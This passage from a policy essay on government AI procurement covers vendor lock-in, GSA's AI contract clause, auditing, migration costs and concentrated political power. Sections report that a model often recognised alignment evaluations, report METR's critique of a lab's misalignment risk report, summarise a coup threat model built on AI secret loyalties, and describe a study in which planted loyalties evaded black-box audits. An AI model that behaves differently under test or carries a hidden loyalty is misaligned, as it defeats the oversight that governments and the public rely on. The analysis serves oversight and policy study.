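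Dudley (2024) investigated the offer in *Microsoft's "Free" Plan to Upgrade Government Cybersecurity Was Designed to Box Out Competitors and Drive Profits*, published by ProPublica. Former Microsoft salespeople told her they expected agencies to keep the upgrades and start paying when the trial ended, because removing them would be costly and disruptive. Agencies did keep and pay for the upgrades, and some dropped competing security products. Microsoft said it was responding to an urgent government request for better security.

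Microsoft's commercial list prices give a rough idea of what such an upgrade costs. In 2022 the company charged businesses $36 per user per month for the standard package and $57 for the advanced one, a difference of about $2.5 million a year for an organization with 10,000 users. Government prices differ, and the agencies got real security tools for their money. But they chose the supplier when the price was zero, so they had little reason to check whether another company could provide the same protection for less.

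In September 2025, Microsoft joined OneGov and offered its Copilot AI assistant free for up to 12 months to agencies that already had G5 licenses. The earlier free upgrade had increased the number of agencies that qualified for this offer.

### The White House memo on buying AI

The main federal policy against AI lock-in predates the one-dollar deals. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. In it, OMB tells agencies to seek contract terms that make prices transparent, transfer the supplier's knowledge to government staff, and let agencies move their data and models. Suppliers may not train commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's explicit consent.

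Data portability is fairly simple to write into a contract. An agency can require its files back in a common format and test the export in advance. Model portability is harder, because a frontier lab won't hand over the weights of its best model. Even if an agency pays to adapt the model to its own work, the adapted version usually runs only on the lab's systems. The agency can keep the material for rebuilding the service elsewhere, such as its instructions, training examples and test cases.

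Knowledge transfer addresses the weakness that left HMRC unable to challenge Capgemini's work estimates. Agency staff need to run the tests and change the instructions themselves while the supplier is still there to answer questions, because a handbook delivered in the last month of a contract won't help much.

The memo binds agencies, not companies, so it affects a supplier only once an agency writes the memo's terms into a contract. GSA announced the first one-dollar deals four months after the memo called for transparent pricing. A month before those deals were due to end, agencies still had no public renewal price for Claude. Under a reseller's terms for Gemini, customers would have to renew "at a per user price", but the terms did not include the price.

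### GSA's AI clause, from draft to policy

GSA has tried to turn such principles into standard contract language. It published a first draft of its AI clause (552.239-7001) on March 6, 2026, and a heavily revised version on June 17. The final text took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its published regulations. The deviation remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

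As of December 2026, the clause is in force, but GSA has not yet made it a permanent regulation. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in a November update to the Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog through which agencies buy Claude and ChatGPT. The clause doesn't cover AI agreements that the Pentagon negotiates for itself.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
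|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI sold to the government or used by a contractor in its work | Large language models (LLMs) that process government data | LLM products the government buys, but not a contractor's internal tools |
| Data ownership | Government owns its data, including usage records, and rights in related improvements and feedback | Contractors keep their intellectual property and existing data | Defines which usage records reveal how the government works |
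| Usage rights | Irrevocable license for any lawful use, with no refusals based on a supplier's own policies | Narrower license | Clause overrides conflicting supplier terms |
| Disclosure | Broad duties to document the system and report problems | Exception for trade secrets | Notice of harmful changes, and records of what AI agents did |
| Testing | Government may test without revealing its methods | Government may suspend use until problems are fixed | Government may test the system as deployed and suspend use at any time |

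The data rules could affect later competitions. A supplier that promises never to train on an agency's documents can still learn a lot from how the agency's staff work. If tax officials keep abandoning the same task halfway through, for example, the supplier can spot the problem before its rivals do and offer to solve it at the next re-tender. Palantir gained this kind of head start in the NHS.

The June draft protected records that revealed "government usage context" but didn't define the phrase. Tillipman (2026) pointed out in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* that the contractor would decide which records to protect and wouldn't have to write the decision down. The final definition closely follows a test she proposed. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers records that exist because the government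 used the model and that, alone or together, reveal how the government works or support a significant inference about its nonpublic activities. This is a clear improvement, but the contractor still holds the records, so an agency may never learn that the contractor misclassified some of them.

### Objections from suppliers and civil-society groups

The first draft alarmed suppliers and some advocates of stronger AI regulation. Its license would have allowed agencies "any lawful" use, the same standard the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic. Nextgov's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks* (2026) reports that industry groups thought this could invite misuse. ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), a letter from an AI policy group, expressed "grave concerns" about the changes, including the irrevocable license.

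Banning refusals also posed a practical problem. Tillipman (2026) explained in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* that a lab may block some medical questions because its model gives confident but wrong answers to them. The draft required suppliers to remove such limits and also to make their models truthful. It did not specify who would pay if an agency relied on a wrong answer that the lab would otherwise have blocked.

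Many suppliers objected to being responsible for other companies' models. Under the March draft, a small firm selling a document tool that runs on Claude would be answerable for Anthropic's compliance, although the firm would have no power to inspect or direct Anthropic. A false certification could expose the firm to triple damages under federal fraud law. Large companies can absorb this risk more easily than small ones, so a clause meant to reduce lock-in could leave the government with fewer suppliers.

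Palantir made a similar complaint about the June draft and asked GSA to withdraw it completely. It called the idea that a platform provider should answer for models it doesn't control "fundamentally flawed and irrational" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir is right that it can't retrain another company's model, but it chooses which models to offer, and it is often the only company in the chain with an agency contract. If it has no responsibility for those models, the agency may have nobody to hold to account.

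As a compromise, GSA's final clause requires contractors to use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors, and passes its duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this limit, saying that a company that publishes a model for anyone to download may never see the data. GSA also exempted models whose weights, code and training data are all public from the requirement to pass down certain foreign-control rules. Models with only public weights don't get this exemption, though they are often the most practical alternative to a closed lab's models.

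Civil-society groups were more worried about political influence. The early drafts required "unbiased AI principles", based on a presidential order against "woke AI". GSA removed most of that language but kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but didn't know what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final version a significant improvement but warned that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

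This concern is reasonable after the government's treatment of Anthropic. An agency that can choose its own tests and suspend a model at any time can put strong pressure on a lab. But if agencies published the tests in full, suppliers could train their models to pass them. Tillipman suggests that agencies publish their criteria and give suppliers a chance to fix any failures. The individual test questions could stay secret.

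### Auditing a model

Suppose a tax authority's model marks a shopkeeper's return for investigation, and she appeals. An auditor has to find out what the system did that day. This takes more information than the subpostmasters needed from Horizon, because an accounting system follows fixed rules, while an AI model may give different answers to the same question. If the auditor runs her return 100 times and the model marks it 30 times, a single rerun would most likely not have marked it.

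The version of the model that marked her return may already be gone, because labs retire old versions quickly. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would shut down one of its models on November 30. Users had 61 days to move, but a tax appeal can take more than a year, so the lab would have to keep the old version for an appeal long after it stopped selling it.

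The system instructions matter as much as the model version. These are the standing directions that the agency or supplier sends with each request, usually out of the user's sight. If someone adds an instruction to treat cash businesses as high-risk, the shopkeeper's result may change even though the model hasn't. The auditor needs every version of these instructions, with the date of each change and the name of whoever made it.

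Logs should show which documents the system retrieved, what it did with them, and whether a human reviewed the answer. For AI agents, GSA's clause requires a summary of intermediate actions, sources and human access. This requirement covers only functions that the system performs and records. The clause also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A model's stated reason for marking the return may differ from what drove the result.

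The authority also needs to run its own tests on the live system. A lab's demonstration model may lack the filters, instructions and data connections that affect real taxpayers. GSA's clause lets the government test the same version of the system that its users have, and requires the contractor to make best efforts to provide the tools.

Finally, the authority needs notice of updates early enough to test them. Under GSA's clause, a contractor replacing a model must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions together for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and try to arrange access.

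The rule is weaker for changes that make an existing model worse. The contractor must report such a change within seven days of identifying it, but may not identify it until long after it happened. If the authority processes 20,000 returns a day, the worse model could handle 140,000 in those seven days alone.

### Why an inspection can miss a fault

Even an auditor with all this access may not find a rare fault. If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss it is

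(1 − p)^n

A set of 300 tests has only about a 5 percent chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1 percent of cases, but a 97 percent chance of missing one that occurs in one case in 10,000. Among 10 million tax returns, the rarer fault would affect 1,000 people. The authority would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and a reviewer who checked 100 answers a day would need 300 working days. Tests aimed at likely weak points can find the fault with fewer tries, but only if somebody guesses correctly where to look.

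The formula also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model will act against its developers' intentions. A model that notices a test doesn't necessarily behave better because of it, but if it does, running more of the same tests won't reveal the problem.

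Inspecting a lab's own safety work has limits too. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But it judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

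METR's experience is a good argument for giving auditors access to confidential material, even though they may not be able to certify that a model is safe. An agency should also keep checking a random sample of real decisions after deployment, using reviewers who haven't seen the model's answers. At the tax authority, staff would examine some returns the model had passed as well as those it had flagged. These checks would catch common errors even if the model could recognize a formal test, but could miss very rare ones.

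### A checklist for contracts

The checklist draws on GSA's clause, the OMB memo and the earlier cases. The first six rows mainly guard against lock-in, and the others help the agency find out what a model does or has done.

| Contract clause | What it should require | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal price | A maximum price per token or user after any trial, agreed before the trial starts | Agencies kept Microsoft's free upgrades and then had to pay for them |
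| Spending limit | Alerts and a cap on usage charges | A few heavy users can multiply a token bill |
| Export | Data, instructions and test cases in a format the agency has already tried on another system | An IRS contract promised to return data but not to make it usable |
| Handover | Paid help from the supplier after the contract ends, with an exit plan tested every year | The NHS reached its break clause without a replacement |
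| Protected rights | Outside approval before officials trade away competition or benchmarking | HMRC gave up both in return for short-term savings |
| Usage data | No use of the agency's activity records for sales or product planning | An incumbent learns what the agency needs before its rivals do |
| Records | Model versions, instructions and logs kept until all appeals are over | Fujitsu never recorded some changes to branch accounts |
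| Updates | Advance notice, with old and new models available together | A replacement model may fail at the agency's work |
| Testing | Access to the live system, with criteria published in advance | A demonstration model may behave differently, and secret criteria invite political pressure |
| Independent audit | Access for an outside examiner, which affected people can request | The Post Office controlled the investigation of its own system |
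| Other companies' models | Matching duties for the lab when another firm sells its model | A small contractor can't make a lab produce records |

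## How AI differs from the older franchises

The table compares the eight arrangements covered so far. El Salvador is only a partial case, because its law gives Google priority without excluding other suppliers.

| Case | Form of exclusivity | Price control | Inspection rights | Outcome at renewal | What ended it or could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electric utilities | By law, within a territory | State commission, based on costs | Commission | Many franchises have no set term | A city buys the assets, or the law changes |
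| US cable television | By city franchise or in practice; only in practice after 1992 | Opening bid, then weak or changing regulation | City, often without the auditors to use them | Seven of 3,516 communities changed supplier | A second company builds a network |
| British tax computing | By contract from 2009 | Competition in 2004, then negotiation and profit sharing | HMRC, through open books | EDS lost in 2004; Capgemini won extensions | HMRC rebuilt its staff and divided the work |
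| Post Office Horizon | In practice | Negotiated contract | Post Office, but not subpostmasters | Repeated extensions | Accenture takes over in 2027, if the handover succeeds |
| US military launches | In practice, 2006 to 2015 | Negotiation, with payments for capacity | Pentagon auditors, after officials waived some cost data | ULA won a large multi-year order | SpaceX qualified to compete |
| NHS data platform | In practice | Competition in 2023 | NHS England | Extension to 2029 | New competition planned for 2027 |
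| El Salvador and Google | Priority by law | Google's offer, with no rival bids | Buyers' own internal auditors | Not due until about 2030 | Google's offer falls short, or the law changes |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | In practice, on classified networks | Negotiated contract | Pentagon, which tested models before use | Government ban before any renewal | Pentagon cleared other labs |

Only the Inland Revenue and seven cable communities changed their main supplier through a planned re-tender. SpaceX broke the launch monopoly after building a rocket largely for other customers, and Anthropic lost its position in a political dispute. A government that expects competition to return when an AI contract expires therefore has few precedents to rely on. But AI models are easier to replace than cable networks in some important ways.

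### Rival models are close

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones. Raschka took each open model's score on a common index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears.

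Governments that won't use a Chinese model face a longer gap. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements also put the gap in months. Epoch AI, a research group, found that it has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which are more like an agency's own casework. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public scores may overstate the open models' abilities.

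The closed models also perform similarly. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) listed scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi scored 55, and the leading OpenAI and Google models on the list scored 53. Kimi cost half as much as Opus 5.5. The Pentagon, by contrast, waited more than eight years for a second company that could launch its larger satellites.

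Models with similar scores still aren't interchangeable. The Pentagon's Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had championed the switch, so his account isn't neutral evidence.

### Models age faster than cables

A city that replaced its cable company needed either the old company's network or a new one, but a government can switch AI labs without taking over the old lab's data centers. Models also become outdated quickly, as does some of the work done to adapt them.

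During a six-month software project, engineers at the financial data company Bloomberg switched from one Claude model to a newer one, which could handle problems that they had spent weeks writing code to work around. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models were improving faster than the software around them.

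This gives a government more chances to compare suppliers. A careful agency has to test every new version of its current model anyway, and it could run a rival's model through the same tests at little extra cost. A city with a 15-year cable franchise had no similar opportunity.

### How much of a migration AI can do

Changing suppliers usually means rewriting software, and AI can do some of that work cheaply. *SDAD* (2026) summarizes a year-long study at Google in which three developers completed 39 software migrations with a language model's help. The model wrote about three quarters of the 595 code changes, and participants reported that the work took roughly half as long as before. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) tested an AI agent on parts of an old business system. The average migration took about five minutes and cost $4.19, and the most complex ones averaged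 $10.23.

But these figures mostly measure code production, which is only part of a migration. Corchero and colleagues' system generated 2,333 proposed changes, and the teams responsible for the software had accepted 729 of them by the end of June 2026.

| | C++ build files | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 2,039 | 294 |
| Accepted | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
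| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

The C++ changes probably did better because the system could build each project and run its tests before asking anyone to review it. A Python change could pass all the automatic checks and still fail once a team used it. Neither campaign had a deadline, so a government with an expiring contract would have a stronger reason to finish. The team estimated that the accepted changes replaced well over a thousand person-days of manual work.

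Government systems can be even harder to check. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) explains that organizations often have to run the old and new systems side by side until they trust the replacement, and that they lack test data for unusual cases. Users may also depend on the old system's mistakes. If a tax system has rounded a credit incorrectly for 20 years, a correct replacement could suddenly change thousands of bills.

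AI may therefore lower switching costs by less than one would expect from the coding figures. In the earlier re-tendering example, switching cost 60 and saved 10 a year. Suppose 20 of the 60 goes on code and the rest on testing, approval and retraining. If AI halves the cost of the code, switching still costs 50, and the buyer recovers that in five years instead of six.

The Canadian province of Alberta reports much larger savings. Its technology minister, Glubish, writes in *They Said It Would Cost $54 Million. We Said “No Thanks”* that outside companies would have charged about C$54 million over four years to replace one system for managing public buildings. The province canceled the procurement and had a small team of public servants use AI tools to build the replacement and a second system. After ten months, the team had spent C$858,000, and 643 employees were using the two systems. Glubish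 expects the finished work to cost C$2.64 million.

He is comparing a projection with an estimate, and he is promoting his own program. He also acknowledges that companies bidding on vague requirements charge for the risk. Still, both systems are in daily use after three failed attempts to replace them since 2016, so the example is hard to dismiss.

Alberta may be exchanging one kind of dependence for another. It plans to replace 185 old systems with 16 that it will own, according to AWNA's *Alberta sets North American standard for AI*. But The Logic reports that the province built its AI tools on Anthropic's models. Alberta wrote the software that connects its agents to those models, which should make it easier to bring in another lab.

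### Why the platform is harder to replace than the model

Bloomberg's Python migration tool shows how small the connection to a model can be. It has about 4,300 lines of ordinary code and 3,600 lines of instructions and reference documents, but only 230 lines, about 3 percent of the total, deal with the model. Line counts are a poor measure of effort, and the engineers would have to retest their instructions if they switched to another lab's model, but they could keep most of what they had built.

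The platform, by contrast, holds the data connections and the tools that staff use every day, as Maven does. If a lab sells those along with its model, replacing the lab also means migrating to a new platform.

The Pentagon changed AI models while it expanded its use of Palantir's Maven platform. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the department had stopped using Claude and had to move to other models. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a larger licensing arrangement for Maven had taken effect on October 1.

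Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Claude had "no operational impact" and that users building AI applications could choose among several companies' models. Palantir sells the platform, so he had good reason to play down the disruption. He also said the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Competition among labs can therefore strengthen a platform company, because cheaper and better models make its product more attractive without giving customers another platform.

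### What a supplier learns from government work

A supplier that handles government work may gain data its rivals can't get. Grogan argues that training on public text gives a lab no lasting advantage, and that any data advantage comes from the data it collects while serving particular customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead of open models by training directly on users' feedback. Neither has measured how large the advantage would be for a government supplier.

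An incumbent AI supplier's advantage over rivals could be substantial for specialized work. If tax officials correct a model's mistakes on 50,000 returns, those corrections become valuable training examples. A rival might have an equally good general model but no way to learn how officials handle the difficult cases. A contract can prohibit the lab from training on the corrections, but the agency would still need to keep a copy to give to the next supplier.

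Bloomberg's experience suggests that operating records matter for migration as well. Source code alone didn't show which programs were still in use or which versions ran on which machines. The engineers learned this from production logs. They considered the logs essential for the Python changes, but ran no controlled comparison without them. A challenger for a government contract would be at a disadvantage if only the incumbent had such logs.

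### Agents with access to many systems

An AI agent that can act in an agency's systems needs permission to access each one. If a benefits agency lets one supplier's agents read applications, check tax records, send letters and change payments across 12 systems, a new supplier would need security approval for all 12. Its engineers would also have to check how the agents move information between systems, which could involve up to 66 pairs. The agency might reasonably keep an agent it disliked to avoid this work.

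The case for this risk still rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. In September, a US official told Vincent, "I can't build agents" on the Pentagon's unclassified chat portal, so at least some federal users were not yet building them.

Large software companies have a head start because they already supply the systems that agents would use. A company that already stores email and documents can more easily connect an agent to them. Lyu and colleagues put Microsoft's British public-sector contracts since 2018 at more than £1 billion, nearly three times the total for Palantir, the next-largest supplier.

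Broad access doesn't always make a government dependent on the lab, however. Alberta built its own Claude agents, which reviewed more than 466 million lines of government code in about 20 hours. Bloomberg's Python agent could work only within one software project at a time and had no network access. An agency that controls permissions this way and keeps its own record of them can more easily transfer them to another supplier.

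### When officials can no longer do the work alone

The Inland Revenue lost much of its computing expertise when staff moved to EDS. AI could weaken an agency's skills even if everyone stays, because people get less practice at tasks the software does for them. The staff list would look the same, so managers might not notice the loss until the system failed.

The clearest measurements come from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. Before the centers introduced AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients. A few months afterward, they found one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the drop. The results may also not apply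 to tax inspectors or benefits officers.

The evidence from government shows growing reliance on AI but doesn't measure lost skill. One US official told Vincent that staff had to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. In Britain, a participant in interviews by Lyu and colleagues, who also found many councils poorly prepared to use AI, said that council traffic to ChatGPT was growing by well over a thousand users a month. Poor preparation isn't evidence that staff have lost skills, since they may never have learned them.

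An agency can become dependent even if its officials keep all their skills. Suppose an office with 100 caseworkers decides 10,000 claims a week with AI and could decide only 2,500 without it. If the supplier withdrew for four weeks, the office would fall 30,000 claims behind. To keep an alternative available, the office would need training and either spare staff or a second AI system.

Agencies could measure the loss of skill by having officials decide a sample of cases without AI each year and comparing their speed and accuracy with earlier results. They should start before they adopt the AI, since they can't reconstruct the baseline afterward.

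### How an unreleased model changes the comparison

Raschka's figures cover only publicly available models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a lab offered one ministry an internal model six months ahead of its best public model, an open model three months behind the public frontier would be nine months behind what the ministry uses. Switching to the open model might matter little to a program that summarizes letters, but it could matter a great deal to a team that has to find software flaws before attackers do.

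The lead would also let the lab charge more. In the re-tendering example, the incumbent could charge just under 102 a year for a five-year contract when its rival charged 90. If the unreleased model were worth another 30 a year to the ministry, the incumbent could charge just under 132.

Comparing one lab's private model with its rivals' public models may overstate that lab's lead, because the rivals may have strong private models too. A government can't tell unless the labs let it test their private models. Federal agencies' use of Anthropic's Mythos showed that a new model can be attractive even when other suppliers are available.

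### Which historical predictions still apply

The predictions about contracts and people mostly apply to AI too. A company may charge little at first to win a more profitable renewal, and officials may give up inspection rights for immediate savings. The incumbent will know more than its rivals about how an agency works. If it also keeps the only complete records, people harmed by a decision will struggle to challenge it, as subpostmasters did.

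The predictions based on physical assets are weaker for AI, at least for models. Williamson expected a cable company's network to protect it from rivals at renewal, but a lab's model may be obsolete before the contract ends. The AI market also has several close competitors, so "natural monopoly" describes it poorly. Both arguments would be much stronger if one lab gained a large private lead, or if agencies let a single company run the platform that connects their systems.

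The older cases offer no good guide to a product that can help customers leave its supplier. An agency could use one lab's model to rewrite the software that ties it to that lab, or to an older contractor. The older suppliers also didn't sell AI agents that could carry out decisions across a dozen government systems. Before replacing one, an agency would have to find out everything the agent had been doing.

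## From dependence on a supplier to concentrated political power

The National Audit Office criticized Capgemini's prices and HMRC's weak control over projects, but it didn't accuse the company of influencing tax policy. Anthropic earned far less from the Pentagon, yet its refusal to drop two contract terms affected how the military could use AI. A government can lose political power to a supplier through a fairly small contract, and it doesn't necessarily lose any by overpaying one for years.

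### Overcharging and power over the state

Suppose a tax authority pays an AI company £500 million a year for a service worth £400 million. Taxpayers lose £100 million a year, which a better audit or a new tender might recover. Now suppose the company charges a fair price, but its chief executive tells a minister that a competition investigation is distracting the engineers who keep the tax system running. If the minister has the investigation dropped, the company has influenced a decision that should have nothing to do with its contract. A price cap would not have prevented this, and an audit of the company's bills would not reveal it.

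High prices can add to a supplier's political power, because the profits can pay for lobbying and campaign donations, as Stigler's theory of regulation suggests. But a government that brings prices down has not necessarily limited that power.

### Three routes to concentrated power

A supplier could use its position to win favors from officials. Officials could use a compliant supplier to get around courts, legislators and their own staff. Or a model could secretly serve someone's private interests. Each route takes several steps, and each step can happen only under a particular condition.

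| Route | Link | Condition it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier leverage | An agency comes to depend on one lab | The agency has no tested substitute |
| Supplier leverage | The lab can credibly threaten to withdraw or delay its service | It can afford to lose the contract, and the government can't force it to continue |
| Supplier leverage | Officials grant it a favor outside the contract | Courts, rivals and the press can't see or block the bargain |
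| Compliant supplier | AI takes over work from staff who could refuse or leak | The system works well enough without them |
| Compliant supplier | Leaders use it for something the law forbids | Neither the supplier nor the model refuses |
| Compliant supplier | Courts and legislators fail to stop them | They find out too late, or officials ignore them |
| Hidden loyalty | Someone trains a model to favor a person or group | That person can influence the training, and colleagues don't notice |
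| Hidden loyalty | The model passes its tests | Auditors don't know what to look for |
| Hidden loyalty | The government gives the model important work | No person or independent system checks the results |

A supplier can gain leverage without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how labs use AI internally, describes an "unintentional power seizure" in which governments come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations, and political power shifts to whoever controls that AI. Officials may also regulate the company leniently even if it never threatens them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments regulate companies they also depend on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes.

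An open threat is harder to carry out against a powerful state. In 2025, Elon Musk threatened to retire the Dragon spacecraft but withdrew the threat within hours, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic severely for its refusal. A small country that had dismissed thousands of health workers and come to rely on an AI health service would have fewer ways to retaliate.

If a supplier does whatever officials ask, the danger is in what they might ask for. Government staff can slow down an illegal order, refuse it or tell a reporter about it. If a benefits ministry needed 200 officials to cut off payments to districts that had voted for the opposition, some of them would probably object. One official with an AI agent connected to the payment system might be able to stop the same payments in an afternoon.

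A hidden loyalty could serve a lab's founder, a few of its engineers, a foreign government or the officials who bought the model. Even small effects could matter. A model that helps officials compare bids could rate one businessman's companies slightly higher, and each recommendation might look reasonable by itself.

### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe an extreme version of these risks in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. They ask how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power illegally, including in an established democracy.

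Their argument starts from the fact that rulers need other people's cooperation. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, lawmakers got into the building and voted against the decree, and martial law ended after about six hours. A leader who didn't need soldiers, police or civil servants would not face this obstacle.

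Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove a leader's need for other people's cooperation. First, a head of government or a general could replace people who might refuse an order with AI systems that obey one person. This could happen gradually, with a good reason for each step, such as saving money or keeping soldiers out of danger. By the time the leader gives an illegal order, few of the people who could have refused it would still be in place.

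The second way is through secret loyalties, which don't require the buyer's knowledge. The head of an AI project could build systems that pass security tests and work normally, then act on that person's behalf once the military depends on them. If AI does much of the work of building its successors, a loyalty might also carry over from one generation to the next, with fewer engineers in a position to notice it.

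The third is exclusive access. A few people in a lab or a government could have sole use of AI systems that are better than human experts at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design. They could use them to weaken their opponents before anyone recognized that a coup was under way.

An exclusive franchise could make all three easier. If one lab supplied the army, the police and the tax authority, a single hidden loyalty in its models could affect all of them. A close relationship between the lab and one ministry might also give that ministry sole access to an unreleased model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They also want labs to enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with more than one group.

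Secret loyalties in a model are difficult to detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty in small open models. Outside tests mostly missed it, while checks of the training data could find it. A government that can question a model but can't inspect how the lab trained it may be relying on the weaker method.

### Doubts about feasibility, rival labs and institutions

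The coup argument concerns AI much more capable than today's. Current models can write software and analyze intelligence, but they can't guard a building or arrest a legislator. A sudden armed takeover by machines is therefore the least plausible kind of coup in the near term. But replacing analysts, auditors and caseworkers doesn't require robots, and it would remove some of the people most likely to notice an abuse.

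Each route also needs several things to go wrong. If a route required three independent failures, each with a 30 percent chance, the chance of all three would be under 3 percent. But the failures are related, because secrecy makes it easier to plant a loyalty, pass an audit and avoid a lawsuit. If the first failure had a 30 percent chance and raised the chance of each of the others to 70 percent, the chance of all three would be about 15 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how treating related failures as independent can understate the risk.

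Rival labs might limit what any one group could do. Open models trail the best public closed ones by only a few months, so an advantage based on a better model might not last. But a rival's model is little help against a system already running on military networks, unless someone with authority can deploy the rival's model there. The rival may also be working for the same government.

Anyone who tried to take power through AI would also have to trust it with tasks they couldn't check. This might deter a cautious person, but an attempt that went ahead could hand control to a system that nobody had made safe.

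Democratic institutions are probably the best reason to doubt that a coup would succeed in a country like the United States. A federal judge blocked the government's first orders against Anthropic within a month. In November 2026, Democrats won control of Congress from the president's party (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). State and local officials run American elections, so no single office could easily alter the results.

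In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate abuses inside federal agencies. A judge ruled eight months later that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors. Courts also rely on officials to carry out their orders, so they could lose some power if AI let a leader govern without those officials' cooperation.

### Election spending in 2026

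The AI industry has tried to influence American politics most visibly through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The money came from two opposing camps, both with donors connected to leading AI labs. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also large donors. Anthropic is a major backer of the rival network, Public First, which favors tighter rules. Another count puts the total at $72.3 million, with groups in favor of stricter rules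 outspending the industry side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million (Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*).

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned against reading the result as a simple victory for industry money. It was at least as much a defeat for Public First, which had spent more.

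The industry did badly in November. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. Cryptocurrency groups accounted for roughly two thirds of the two industries' spending, so that record doesn't isolate the effect of AI money. Before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

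AI groups' election spending was only partly aimed at competitive races. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an Intercept investigation, tracked the spending shortly before the election. It found that only 5 percent of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats.

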